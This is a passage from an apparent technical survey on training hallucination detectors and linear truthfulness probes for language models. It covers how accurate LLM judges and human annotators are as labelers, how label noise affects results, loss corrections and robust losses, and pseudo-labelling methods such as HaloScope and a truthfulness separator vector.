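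For this reason, *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses two other measures to compare automated labelers with people. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Bias is the share of outputs the labeler marks as hallucinations minus the share people mark. The table shows both measures, calculated from the published figures, and its last row is for a judge at Jain and colleagues' limits.

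| Task | Hallucinated or invalid, missed | Truthful or valid, flagged | Agreement | Kappa | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.5% | 8.5% | 95.3% | 0.91 | +4 |
| TRIVIA+ | 18% | 29% | 74.9% | 0.49 | +13 |
| Feedback on code | 75% | 4% | 91% | 0.24 | −2 |

The judge of code feedback misses three quarters of the errors, but it has the smallest bias because it also flags some valid feedback, and the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. If a judge like this labeled the 10,000 answers in the running example, it would flag 500 of the 2,000 hallucinated answers, as many as the complaints did. It would also flag 320 truthful answers, so 39% of its hallucination labels would be wrong.

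The LLM judges of code feedback accepted plausible errors, as LLM judges are reputed to do, but the judges in the other two rows were too strict. A likely reason is that those two had something to check answers against. GPT-5 mini had reference answers, and the TRIVIA+ judge had the source passage and instructions to accept an answer only if the passage supported every part of it. Jain and colleagues' judges had to work out for themselves what was wrong with each program. Fujikawa and Sato report that the correct answers GPT-5 mini rejected were typically hedged or incomplete.

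The code feedback judges' errors also depended on the input. If each of the 14 judges had caught a random 25% of the invalid feedback, a majority vote would have caught about 4% of it, but the actual majority caught 19%. The judges must have caught many of the same errors and missed many of the same others, which limits how much adding more judges can help. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges called it invalid raised the share caught to 31%, and 95.5% of valid feedback was still accepted.

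Fujikawa and Sato's 95.3% excludes some difficult cases. Whenever GPT-5 mini labeled an answer hallucinated, they had it check again and discarded the answer if the second verdict was favorable. This removed 147 of the 2,000 answers. The judge's first verdicts were right between 88% and 96% of the time, depending on how many of those 147 answers were actually false. On the data they used to train and test detectors, the same procedure discarded about 3% of trivia answers but up to 25% of answers to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The remaining labels are probably more accurate, but the remaining answers are also easier to judge than the model's full output.

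They also had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, relabel 3,600 test answers. It agreed with GPT-5 mini on 94.1% of them. Their detectors were trained on GPT-5 mini's labels, and their average AUROC fell by 0.013 to 0.024 when scored against the second judge's labels. The drop was 0.04 to 0.06 on biomedical questions, where the judges disagreed mostly about lists that were partly correct. Some of these disagreements are about definitions rather than facts. For example, *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal to answer as a hallucination, while *CHORD* by Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) counts "I don't know" as truthful. A developer who merges datasets with different rules adds label noise even if every labeler followed the rules.

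Instead of using a judge, some benchmarks instruct a model to write a false answer and label the result as hallucinated. Chen and colleagues point out that the model may not comply, and that the supposedly truthful answers may also contain hallucinations. Such data are also unrealistically easy to classify. A detector that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, which uses instructed hallucinations, but 0.663 on TRIVIA+, where the hallucinations occurred naturally.

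### Human annotation in TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues took the questions and passages for TRIVIA+ from five existing question-answering datasets. Half of the passages are longer than 2,800 characters, and the longest has 94,000. They put the questions to a large commercial model and kept those where its answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference, so that annotators would find more hallucinations in the same amount of time. Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B then answered the same questions.

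Eighteen annotators, all fluent in English, went through two rounds of training. They labeled each sentence of an answer as supported by the passage, contradicted by it, not mentioned in it, or supplementary (making no relevant claim). For the first third of the data, two annotators labeled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more joined, and then another two if there was still no clear majority. Chen and colleagues then estimated each annotator's reliability with the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method that infers error rates from patterns of agreement. They dropped several unreliable annotators and had three people label each of the remaining answers. The final dataset has 3,224 answers, and 1,123 of them (35%) are unfaithful to the passage.

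After training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two annotators who agreed were right 89% of the time. If annotators made mistakes independently, agreeing pairs would be right 92% of the time with two possible labels, and should be right more often with four. The actual figure is lower, so annotators may tend to mislabel the same sentences, as the LLM judges did. Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a kappa of 0.46 on answers that had three independent votes.

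Labels are less reliable when they make finer distinctions. In an audit of 120 examples for *HIVE* (2026), a detector for another kind of language model, automatic labels were 92.5% accurate on whether an answer was correct but only 78.3% accurate on the type of hallucination. The human annotators also agreed with each other less often on the type (83%) than on correctness (94%).

Chen and colleagues suspect that long passages made annotation especially hard. Tired readers may well overlook a contradiction or miss the sentence that supports a claim, but the study did not measure fatigue or compare annotators' accuracy on short and long passages. Detectors did score worse on long passages. The judge's F1 fell from 0.712 on passages under 1,000 characters to 0.621 on those over 5,000. Much of this drop may reflect the lower share of unfaithful answers for long passages (28%, against 40% for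 short ones) rather than reading difficulty. The F1 of a judge with the same error rates at every length would still fall from about 0.73 to 0.64. The fine-tuned detector's drop, from 0.725 to 0.504, is too large to explain this way.

Answer length also affects the labels, because an answer counts as unfaithful if even one sentence is contradicted by the passage or not mentioned in it. One example answer gives the correct dates of the Battle of Gettysburg but counts as unfaithful because it adds that there were over 50,000 casualties, a number missing from the passage. Labeling whole answers this way turns a constant error rate for sentences into input-dependent noise for answers. If annotators wrongly reject 3% of supported sentences, they mislabel 3% of faithful one-sentence answers but 14% of faithful five-sentence answers.

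### Four kinds of noisy labels

TRIVIA+ comes with four sets of deliberately noisy labels:

- Weak supervision uses an LLM judge's verdicts in place of the human labels.
- Dissenting worker picks an annotator at random and restores every label on which that person disagreed with the final verdict, adding more annotators until there is enough noise. This imitates poor training of staff.
- Dissenting label picks individual dissenting votes at random, which imitates poor quality control.
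- Random flipping reverses a random share of the final labels.

Only random flipping is independent of the answer's content. Chen and colleagues state that all noise levels are 15%, but the judge's labels are 74.9% accurate, so about 25% are wrong.

One experiment kept the same detectors but changed the test labels. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with three further samples and looks for inconsistencies. Three other detectors use the same LLM judge with different prompts: a plain one, one with three examples added, and one that was automatically improved. The last detector is the fine-tuned model. The table gives their F1 scores, with their true performance in the first row.

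| Test labels | SelfCheckGPT | Plain judge | Judge with examples | Judge with improved prompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.675 | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.670 | 0.663 |
| Weak supervision | 0.763 | – | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.708 |
| Dissenting worker | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Dissenting label | 0.644 | 0.651 | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.612 |
| Random flipping | 0.611 | 0.609 | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.620 |

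Two detectors appear to score above 0.9, but their true F1 is about 0.7. The plain judge has no score in that row, evidently because it supplied the labels. The two inflated scores therefore show mainly that a judge gives similar labels when its prompt changes slightly. The score of the fine-tuned model, which learned from human labels, rose by only 0.045.

Random flips lower the scores by 0.043 to 0.085 because they mark correct verdicts as mistakes. Chen and colleagues suggest that dissenting annotators have less effect because they disagree about borderline answers, where detectors already err in both directions. This explanation fits the dissenting-worker row, where no score moved by more than 0.014, but not the dissenting-label row, where every score fell by 0.031 to 0.056.

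The other experiment changed the training labels and kept the human test labels. These are the results for the fine-tuned model:

| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.663 | 0.727 |
| Weak supervision | 0.643 | 0.701 |
| Dissenting worker | 0.638 | 0.698 |
| Dissenting label | 0.632 | 0.684 |
| Random flipping | 0.631 | 0.732 |

The paper's introduction says that input-dependent noise, unlike random noise, hinders detection significantly, but its results section reports no significant difference between the two in training. The table supports the results section. Random flipping gave the lowest F1 but the highest accuracy, slightly above that for clean labels. The judge's labels had the most errors but gave the best F1 of the four noisy sets.

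Even the gap between clean and noisy labels is uncertain. The main text and appendix report no repeated training runs or error bars for these scores. With 645 test answers, an F1 of 0.663 has a standard error of roughly 0.024, about the size of the gaps (0.020 to 0.032). Comparing two detectors on the same answers is somewhat more precise than this suggests, but retraining adds its own variation, and Chen and colleagues chose the fine-tuned model's threshold to maximize F1 on the test set. All four F1 scores from noisy labels are below the clean one, but all four are compared with the same clean run, so an unusually high score on that run would produce the same pattern. The results make a collapse in F1 unlikely at these noise levels, but they are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of several points, and they can't show which kind of noise is worst.

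They also provide little evidence about probes. The fine-tuned detector is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that reads the passage, question and answer as text, and training adjusted about 6.8 million added weights. A linear probe has only a few thousand weights, so it may be less able to memorize individual wrong labels, but it can still learn any mistake that follows a direction in the hidden states, such as a labeler's dislike of long answers.

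## Loss functions and corrections for wrong labels

If a judge's mistakes depend only on whether an output is hallucinated, a developer who knows the two error rates can correct for them. Suppose an LLM judge misses 20% of hallucinated outputs (ρ₁ = 0.20) and flags 5% of truthful ones (ρ₀ = 0.05). In the running example, it gives the label "hallucinated" to 1,600 of the 2,000 hallucinated answers and to 400 of the 8,000 truthful ones. The total of 2,000 is exactly right, so it gives no hint that 800 labels are wrong. A probe trained on these labels estimates

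P(ỹ = 1 | x) = 0.05 + 0.75 · P(y = 1 | x)

This probability reaches 0.5 when P(y = 1 | x) is 0.60, so a threshold of 0.5 flags only outputs with at least a 60% chance of being hallucinated. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.425 changes that cutoff to 50%. The ranking needs no correction if the probe can fit these probabilities, but a linear probe can only approximate them, as with the naive probe's target. Correcting the loss during training avoids that problem.

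### Backward and forward correction

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace the usual losses L₁ and L₀ with two new ones, A for outputs labeled hallucinated and B for outputs labeled truthful. The new losses have to equal the usual ones on average, despite the judge's mistakes:

0.80 · A + 0.20 · B = L₁ (for a hallucinated output)

0.05 · A + 0.95 · B = L₀ (for a truthful output)

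Solving the two equations gives

A = (0.95 · L₁ − 0.20 · L₀) / 0.75 = 1.27 · L₁ − 0.27 · L₀

B = (0.80 · L₀ − 0.05 · L₁) / 0.75 = 1.07 · L₀ − 0.07 · L₁

For other error rates, 0.95 becomes 1 − ρ₀, 0.80 becomes 1 − ρ₁, and the divisor becomes 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. For any fixed probe, the corrected loss on the judge's labels has the same expected value as the usual loss on correct labels. When ρ₀ = 0, the result is the PU risk with confirmed cases returned to the pool.

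Like the PU risk, this loss has negative terms and no lower limit, so it needs a penalty on large weights. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the corrected logistic loss is still convex, and their guarantees for linear classifiers assume bounded weights. The part of their error bound that reflects limited data is proportional to 1 / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁). That factor is 1.3 for this judge but 4.8 for a judge that, like the judges of code feedback, misses 75% of errors and flags 4% of valid outputs. By this measure, the second judge would need to provide about 13 times as many labels to be as useful.

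Natarajan and colleagues also offer a version without negative terms. It is ordinary logistic regression with a weight of (1 + ρ₁ − ρ₀)/2 on outputs labeled hallucinated and (1 − ρ₁ + ρ₀)/2 on the rest. Here the weights are 0.575 and 0.425. The correct threshold is then 0.5, but the scores are not probabilities of hallucination, since an output certain to be hallucinated scores 0.84.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extend the first method to more than two classes and call it backward correction. They also propose forward correction, which changes the prediction instead of the loss. The probe outputs p, its estimated probability that the output is hallucinated, and training compares the judge's label with 0.05 + 0.75p, the corresponding probability that the judge would label the output "hallucinated". This loss is never negative,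 but it is not convex. The guarantee covers only the best possible model, which a linear probe can reach if the true probabilities are a sigmoid of a linear score.

### What wrong error rates do

Suppose the developer assumes rates r₁ and r₀ that differ from the true ones. A flexible model trained with either correction then gives each output the score

(0.05 + 0.75 · P(y = 1 | x) − r₀) / (1 − r₀ − r₁)

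with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off, at least under forward correction. Only the difference between the assumed rates affects which outputs score above 0.5. A developer who assumes that the judge errs 10% of the time in both directions ends up flagging the same outputs as one who makes no correction.

Checking a random sample of the judge's labels gives a rough estimate of the rates. About 40 of 200 random answers are hallucinated, so the estimated miss rate has a margin of error of about ±12 percentage points. The detector flags outputs with at least a 42% chance of being hallucinated if the estimate is 32%, and at least a 58% chance if it is 8%. Even the 58% cutoff is slightly better than the uncorrected 60%.

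Patrini and colleagues estimate the error rates without any verified labels. They train an uncorrected network and find the example it scores highest. If that example is certain to be hallucinated, its score should be 1 − ρ₁, or 0.80 here. The method therefore needs near-certain examples, as the estimators of π do. If no output has more than a 71% chance of being hallucinated, the highest score is 0.58, and the developer concludes that the judge misses 42% of hallucinations rather than 20%. Every corrected probability is then 1.4 times too high.

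Their tests include one two-class text task, deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. They flipped 5% of the labels in one class and either 10% or 40% in the other. These are the accuracies of a small word-embedding network on correct labels, averaged over five runs:

| Training loss | No added noise | 5% and 10% | 5% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (no correction) | 86.7% | 85.0% | 58.1% |
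| Backward, known rates | 86.7% | 85.7% | 82.1% |
| Forward, known rates | 86.7% | 85.9% | 80.9% |
| Backward, estimated rates | 87.0% | 85.8% | 77.0% |
| Forward, estimated rates | 87.0% | 85.9% | 73.0% |

Correction gained less than a point with mild noise. With heavy noise, it gained 23 to 24 points when the noise rates were known and 15 to 19 when they were estimated. Some of the gain under heavy noise probably comes just from changing the decision threshold. At noise rates of 5% and 40%, an uncorrected model would be expected to assign an example to the second class only if the example's true chance of belonging there is at least 82%. Moving the threshold would fix that without retraining.

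### Losses that need no error rates

Some losses tolerate random flips without any correction. Write ℓ(z) for the loss on an output labeled hallucinated and ℓ(−z) for the loss if the same output is labeled truthful. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is a constant C for every z. If a random share ρ of all labels is wrong, the average loss on a hallucinated output is

(1 − ρ) · ℓ(z) + ρ · ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ρ) · ℓ(z) + ρC

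and the same holds for truthful outputs with −z in place of z. For ρ below one half, noise shrinks all differences between probes by the same factor, so the best probe stays the best. Absolute error, which is 1 − p for one label and p for the other, is symmetric because the two always sum to 1. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is not. Its sum is 1.4 at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

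Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, credit this result to Ghosh and others and note that with unequal error rates, it requires a classifier with zero loss on correct labels. No truthfulness probe comes close to zero loss. For the judge in the example, a flexible model trained with absolute error still flags only outputs with at least a 60% chance of being hallucinated, because it predicts the majority label among similar outputs. Training with absolute error also pushes every score toward 0 or 1, which discards the probabilities and much of the ranking.

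Zhang and Sabuncu's own loss, generalized cross-entropy, is (1 − a^q)/q, where a is the probability that the probe assigns to the given label and q is a setting. It approaches cross-entropy as q goes to 0 and equals absolute error at q = 1. In *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, Ou and Zhang (2023) derive how hard each loss pushes on an example's score: 1 − a for cross-entropy, a(1 − a) for absolute error, and a^q(1 − a) for generalized cross-entropy. The difference is easiest to see when the judge has labeled a truthful output hallucinated. Suppose the probe rightly gives that output a 2% chance of being hallucinated, so a = 0.02. The table applies these formulas with q = 0.7 and adds forward correction for an output that the example judge labels hallucinated.

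| Probability given to the label | Cross-entropy | Forward correction | Generalized, q = 0.7 | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With cross-entropy, the mislabeled answer in the first row influences the probe almost twice as much as a borderline answer does, while with absolute error it has hardly any effect. But the first row also describes a correctly labeled hallucination that the probe has not yet learned to recognize, and with absolute error that example has just as little effect.

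Symmetric losses such as absolute error can underfit. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, Zhang and Sabuncu reached 38.3% accuracy after 2,000 passes through correctly labeled data with absolute error, compared with 39.9% after seven passes with cross-entropy. Ou and Zhang found a larger gap on CIFAR-100 (9.9% with absolute error and 71.0% with cross-entropy) but almost none on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes (91.9% and 93.0%). They explain that an untrained network spreads its probability over all the classes, so with 100 classes it gives each label about 1%, and at that probability absolute error produces only a small gradient.

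A truthfulness probe has only two classes, so if its weights start at zero, every label starts at a = 0.5. Absolute error's gradient with respect to the logit is largest there, so small initial gradients shouldn't cause underfitting. Ou and Zhang also found that changing only the learning-rate schedule could make robust losses vulnerable to noise and make cross-entropy appear robust. Proofs about the best possible model therefore don't establish which loss will work better in practice.

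### Random flips and linear probes

Theoretical guarantees against label noise are weaker for linear models than for flexible ones. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) describes a theorem that Long and Servedio proved in 2010 about convex potentials, which are convex losses that fall toward zero as the score moves in the direction of the label, such as the logistic loss. For any such loss, there are data on which random label flips make the linear classifier that minimizes the loss no better than guessing, even though another linear classifier makes no mistakes.

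A similar small example shows how random label errors can mislead a probe. Suppose hidden states have two entries, and a quarter of hallucinated outputs are at (1, 0), a quarter at (0.05, 0.25), and half at (0.05, −0.05). Truthful outputs are at the opposite points in the same proportions, and there are equally many of them. The first entry alone classifies everything correctly. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, logistic regression without a penalty learns the weights w = (1.64, 2.60). The hallucinated outputs then get scores z of 1.64, 0.73 and −0.05, respectively, so the probe misclassifies half of them, and likewise half of the truthful outputs.

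Flipped labels change which score minimizes the logistic loss. With correct labels, raising the score of a hallucinated output always lowers the loss. With 20% of labels flipped, the ideal score is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Using the first entry alone, the last three groups would score only about 0.08. A large second weight brings one of them much closer to 1.39, which lowers the total loss even though the other two scores drop by a small amount, to below zero.

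Some convex losses fall outside the theorem and can tolerate random flips. Van Rooyen and colleagues give the example of the unhinged loss, which is 1 − z for one label and 1 + z for the other. It is convex because it is a straight line, and symmetric because the two values always sum to 2. The theorem does not apply to it because it has no lower limit. The same is true of the backward-corrected logistic loss, provided that the developer knows the error rates.

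The unhinged loss has no lower limit, so it requires a penalty on large weights. With that penalty, w in the example points toward the average hallucinated output, and all four groups score above zero. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that every convex potential approaches this solution as the penalty grows, so strong regularization makes most standard methods robust to random label flips. Ordinary logistic regression with a strong penalty also classifies all four groups correctly.

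For a truthfulness probe, a very strong penalty makes w point from the average output labeled truthful to the average output labeled hallucinated. The judge's errors shrink the difference between these averages but don't change its direction. In the running example, 80% of the outputs labeled hallucinated and 5% of those labeled truthful are actually hallucinated, so the difference is 0.75 times what correct labels would give. The direction stays the same under any class-conditional noise with ρ₀ + ρ₁ below 1. However, a difference of averages ignores correlations between the entries of h, which weaker regularization can exploit. Lee, Seo and Lim's finding that the two classes differ mainly by a shift of the mean suggests that this may matter little, at least on controlled data.

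Regularization also limits memorization. In *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) prove that a linear layer trained on fixed features from an image model mostly learns the correct labels if a few directions account for most of the variation in the features and those directions line up with the true classes. The layer would need the remaining directions to memorize individual wrong labels, but the features vary too little along them. Hidden states may meet the first condition but not the second, because much of their variation reflects topic, length and style rather than truth.

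### Dropping examples with high loss

Another approach is to discard examples whose labels look wrong. Mislabeled examples tend to have a high loss early in training, before the model has memorized them. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes co-teaching, in which two models train side by side. Each picks the low-loss examples in every batch for the other to learn from, so that neither simply reinforces its own mistakes. The developer must choose what share of examples to discard.

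That paper concerns telescope images, where the task is to tell real astronomical events from artifacts. It warns that the standard rule takes no account of which class has the wrong labels and may discard informative examples of real events. Subtle hallucinations are exposed to the same risk. Suppose the 2,000 hallucinated answers are half obvious and half subtle, and the judge misses 20% of each. A partly trained probe gives truthful answers a score of 0.05, subtle errors 0.15 and obvious errors 0.75. The developer knows that 8% of the labels are wrong and discards the 800 answers with the highest loss:

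| | Number | Loss | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, labeled hallucinated | 400 | 3.0 | 400 |
| Subtle error, labeled hallucinated | 800 | 1.9 | 400 |
| Obvious error, labeled truthful | 200 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Subtle error, labeled truthful | 200 | 0.16 | 0 |

The filter has removed half of the correctly labeled subtle errors and kept every hallucination that the judge missed, even though the share of correct labels rises from 92% to 95.7%. After retraining, subtle errors will score even lower, so the next round will discard more of them.

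Zhang and Sabuncu build a similar filter into their loss, which becomes constant when the model gives an example's label a probability below 0.5, so that the example no longer affects training. With ten or more classes, a label can have a probability below 0.5 and still be the model's first choice, but with two classes this cutoff would drop every label that contradicts the probe. They start dropping examples only after some initial training, which helps only if the probe has learned to recognize subtle errors by then.

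*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) filters labels by the language model's loss instead of the probe's, ignoring the labels of text segments that contain a token to which the language model assigned very low probability. This is meant to stabilize training, but improbable tokens are also a common warning sign of hallucination, so the filter may remove some of the most useful examples for training the probe. A developer who can have some labels checked by hand would do better to check those of the high-loss segments than to discard them.

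### Tests under realistic noise

The corrections above use one pair of error rates for all outputs, so they can't repair the ranking when a judge flags 20% of subtle errors but 25% of correct specialist answers, as in the earlier example. Symmetric losses don't help either, because most of the labels on subtle errors are wrong.

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) show in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that which examples are mislabeled can matter more than how many. In theory, an ideal two-class classifier withstands uniform flips until half the labels are wrong. On synthetic data with up to ten classes, a small neural network was similarly robust to uniform noise. But its accuracy fell significantly at only 10% and 20% noise when the flips were concentrated on the examples whose true class was clearest. Such flips can create a false class boundary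 far from the real one. Oyen and colleagues found that recent methods for handling noise also lost accuracy when the noise depended on the features.

Loss corrections have had mixed results on real labeling errors. Patrini and colleagues trained on a million clothing images with unreliable labels from the web, and estimated the error rates from 50,000 images that also had verified labels. Forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%, and backward correction to 69.1%. Training on the 50,000 verified labels alone gave 75.2%. Training on the million images with forward correction, and then on the verified ones, gave the best result, 80.4%. Patrini and colleagues did not run the same two stages without the correction, so it is unclear how much the correction contributed.

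For text, Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study of BERT, an older language model widely used for classification. In it, Zhu and others (a different group from the one that studied irreducibility) found that BERT withstood random label flips but was quite vulnerable to errors from automatic labeling. Methods for handling label noise did not always improve BERT's accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Chen and colleagues knew of no earlier study of how such errors affect hallucination detectors, and their own TRIVIA+ experiments varied the labels but not the loss function.

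More recent work on text still relies on robust losses. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) uses a language model to relabel suspicious examples, then trains on them with reverse cross-entropy, which is equivalent to absolute error. It uses this loss because even GPT-4 gets some labels wrong. But the loss's robustness guarantee covers uniform errors, and a language model's errors are unlikely to be uniform.

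Srey, Wu and Luu (2025) ran the closest test on a truthfulness probe in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*. As labels, they use a language model's own stated confidence that each statement is true. They combine cross-entropy with reverse cross-entropy, and use soft bootstrapping, which replaces each label with a weighted average of the label and the probe's current prediction. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) classes soft bootstrapping as label refurbishment.

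Srey and colleagues report that both additions improved accuracy, though too much weight on the probe's own predictions or on the reverse term reduced it. Replacing the combined loss with absolute error gave 62.5% accuracy, and squared error gave 58.2%. The full method scored 68.4% on what appears to be the same dataset of Wikipedia article continuations. A probe trained on correct labels scored 77.8%, so wrong labels still reduced accuracy substantially, even with the robust loss.

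The probe in this test has three hidden layers, so even this test does not cover linear probes. No published study appears to have compared noise corrections or robust losses on a linear truthfulness probe trained on a judge's labels. For now, the case for these methods rests on theory that assumes class-conditional errors and on experiments with other kinds of model. Moving the threshold and strengthening the penalty are easy to do and to check against a small verified sample, so it is reasonable to try them first.

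### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

A developer can also spend money on better labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a fixed budget between correct labels, priced at $1 each, and weak labels produced by a small language model, priced at $0.10 each. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. The table gives the best accuracy they reached at each budget, averaged over three two-class text tasks.

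| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a very small budget, several hundred weak labels improved the model more than a few dozen correct ones. With a large budget, it was best to buy only correct labels. In between, a mixture was best. At $257, the best mixture was roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, with about half the money spent on each. Using the model's uncertainty after the first stage to choose which examples to label correctly raised accuracy at this budget from 77% to 79%, which is within the margin of error.

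These figures depend on models that are now old, and Mallen and Belrose saw the balance shift with larger ones. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten correct labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service allowed, and they found no budget at which weak labels were worth buying.

The two-stage method does not transfer directly to a linear probe. Logistic regression with a penalty has a single best solution, so if the second stage runs until it converges, it erases everything learned in the first. A developer would have to train on both sets together, with a correction for the unverified labels, or penalize the second stage for moving far from the first-stage weights.

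Later results suggest that small probes gain little from very many cheap labels. Srey and colleagues reached 84.6% accuracy on simple true and false statements with only 32 of their automatic labels and 90.4% with the full set, and accuracy leveled off after about 128 labels. Jeong and colleagues' medical study gives more direct evidence for favoring good labels. But it used thousands of them, and neither study reported what its labels cost, so the best split between cheap and good labels is still unknown for a truthfulness probe with a few hundred verified answers.

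## Guessing labels for unchecked outputs from activations

A developer with a few hundred verified answers usually has many thousands that nobody has checked. The developer can guess labels for the unchecked answers from the language model's activations and train a probe on these guesses, called pseudo-labels. This takes almost no work per answer, but the guesses and the probe's inputs often come from the same activations, so the probe can easily learn to repeat a wrong guess.

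### The largest direction of variation

HaloScope, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes its guesses without any labels. It takes the hidden state of the last token of each answer and subtracts the average over all answers, which leaves a centered vector f. Singular value decomposition then finds the direction v₁ along which these vectors vary most, meaning the unit vector that makes the sum of (f·v₁)² as large as possible. The second direction, v₂, does the same among all directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. Each answer gets the score

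ζ = (1/k) · [τ₁(f·v₁)² + … + τₖ(f·vₖ)²]

where k is the number of directions and the singular value τⱼ reflects how much the answers vary along vⱼ. Answers above a threshold get the pseudo-label "hallucinated" and the rest get "truthful". A small neural network with one hidden layer then learns to tell the two groups apart.

On TruthfulQA answers from LLaMA-2-7B, this network reached an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.810 for a classifier trained on full labels. With about 200 test questions, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so we can't tell whether the gap is real. On all four datasets that Du and colleagues tried, the network did better than using ζ directly.

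HaloScope still uses a separate set of 100 labeled answers to choose the layer, the number of directions k and the threshold. For TruthfulQA, that is about one labeled answer for every five unlabeled ones. Trying ten values of k on each of the model's 32 layers gives 320 combinations. An AUROC of 0.75 measured on 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.05, so the best combination may have scored highest partly by chance. The main comparison also omits an obvious baseline, a probe trained directly on those 100 labels.

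### When that direction is not about truth

Du and colleagues assume that hallucinated answers lie farther from the center than truthful ones because they are the minority. Suppose the two classes differ only by a shift of the mean, as Lee, Seo and Lim found, and v₁ points exactly along that shift. If 20% of answers are hallucinated, the average hallucinated answer is four times as far from the center as the average truthful one. At 50% the distances are equal, and above 50% the average truthful answer is farther away.

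Squaring the projection also discards its sign, so answers far from zero in either direction get high scores. The table shows the AUROC after squaring, assuming that hidden states are normally distributed with the same spread in each class and that the unsquared projection has an AUROC of 0.90. The last two rows use the hallucination rates that Fujikawa and Sato measured on long answers.

| Hallucination rate | AUROC of the squared projection |
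|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 45% | 0.54 |
| 67% | 0.37 |

In the last row the pseudo-labels are mostly backward, which the developer would see from the validation answers. Leaving out the square would keep the AUROC at 0.90 in every row. But the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the developer would need a few verified answers to tell which end corresponds to hallucinations.

A worse problem arises if v₁ has nothing to do with truth. A difference between two groups of answers adds variance of p(1 − p)d², where p is one group's share and d is the distance between the group averages. If 20% of answers are hallucinated and their average is at a distance of 1 from the average of the rest, truth contributes 0.16. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 answers in the running example are bulleted lists, and their average is at a distance of 2 from the average of the other answers, in a perpendicular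 direction. Format then contributes 0.1 × 0.9 × 4 = 0.36, so v₁ separates lists from prose.

HaloScope would now label the lists as hallucinated. If lists are false as often as other answers, only 200 of these 1,000 labels are right, and HaloScope labels 1,800 hallucinated answers "truthful". The network trained on these labels learns to detect lists. Adding the second direction doesn't help much, because lists are so far from the center and τ₁ is larger than τ₂. If we ignore the spread within each group, a truthful list still scores about seven times as high as a hallucinated answer in prose.

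The 100 validation answers are the main protection against this. If the score ranks them no better than chance, the developer can try another layer. Du and colleagues also report that directions taken from TriviaQA gave an AUROC of 0.763 on TruthfulQA, so the directions capture something common to both datasets. That could be truth or another feature that goes with wrong answers in both, such as length.

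### A steering vector learned from 32 labels

Park and colleagues start from a few labeled answers instead. Their Truthfulness Separator Vector is a single trainable vector, about 4,000 numbers long for Llama 3.1 8B, that they add to the hidden states at one of the middle layers. The remaining layers process the shifted states as usual. The last token's final hidden state, scaled to length 1, is r. Each class has a prototype, μ_H for hallucinated and μ_T for truthful, which is a running average of that class's r. The probability that an answer is hallucinated is

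p = σ(κ(μ_H − μ_T)·r)

where σ is the sigmoid and κ is a constant. This is a linear probe on r. Training adjusts the steering vector, so that the two classes become easier for the probe to separate.

After fitting the vector to 32 labeled answers, Park and colleagues assign pseudo-labels to the unlabeled ones by optimal transport, a method for matching one set of points to another at the lowest total cost. Here it assigns answers to the two classes as cheaply as possible, with −log of the predicted probability as the cost, while keeping the share of answers in each class fixed. The solution gives each answer a pseudo-label q between 0 and 1, with

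q / (1 − q) = b · (p / (1 − p))²⁰

where b is whatever constant produces the required shares. Because of the power of 20, this is close to ranking the answers by p and cutting the list at the required share. An answer whose odds are just 10% above those at the cutoff gets q = 0.87.

Some of these labels are wrong, so Park and colleagues keep only the 128 answers for which the pseudo-label and the prediction match with the highest confidence. They add these to the labeled set and train again. This gave the AUROC of 0.842 on TruthfulQA mentioned earlier, compared with 0.855 with full labels. As with HaloScope, they used another 100 labeled answers for validation.

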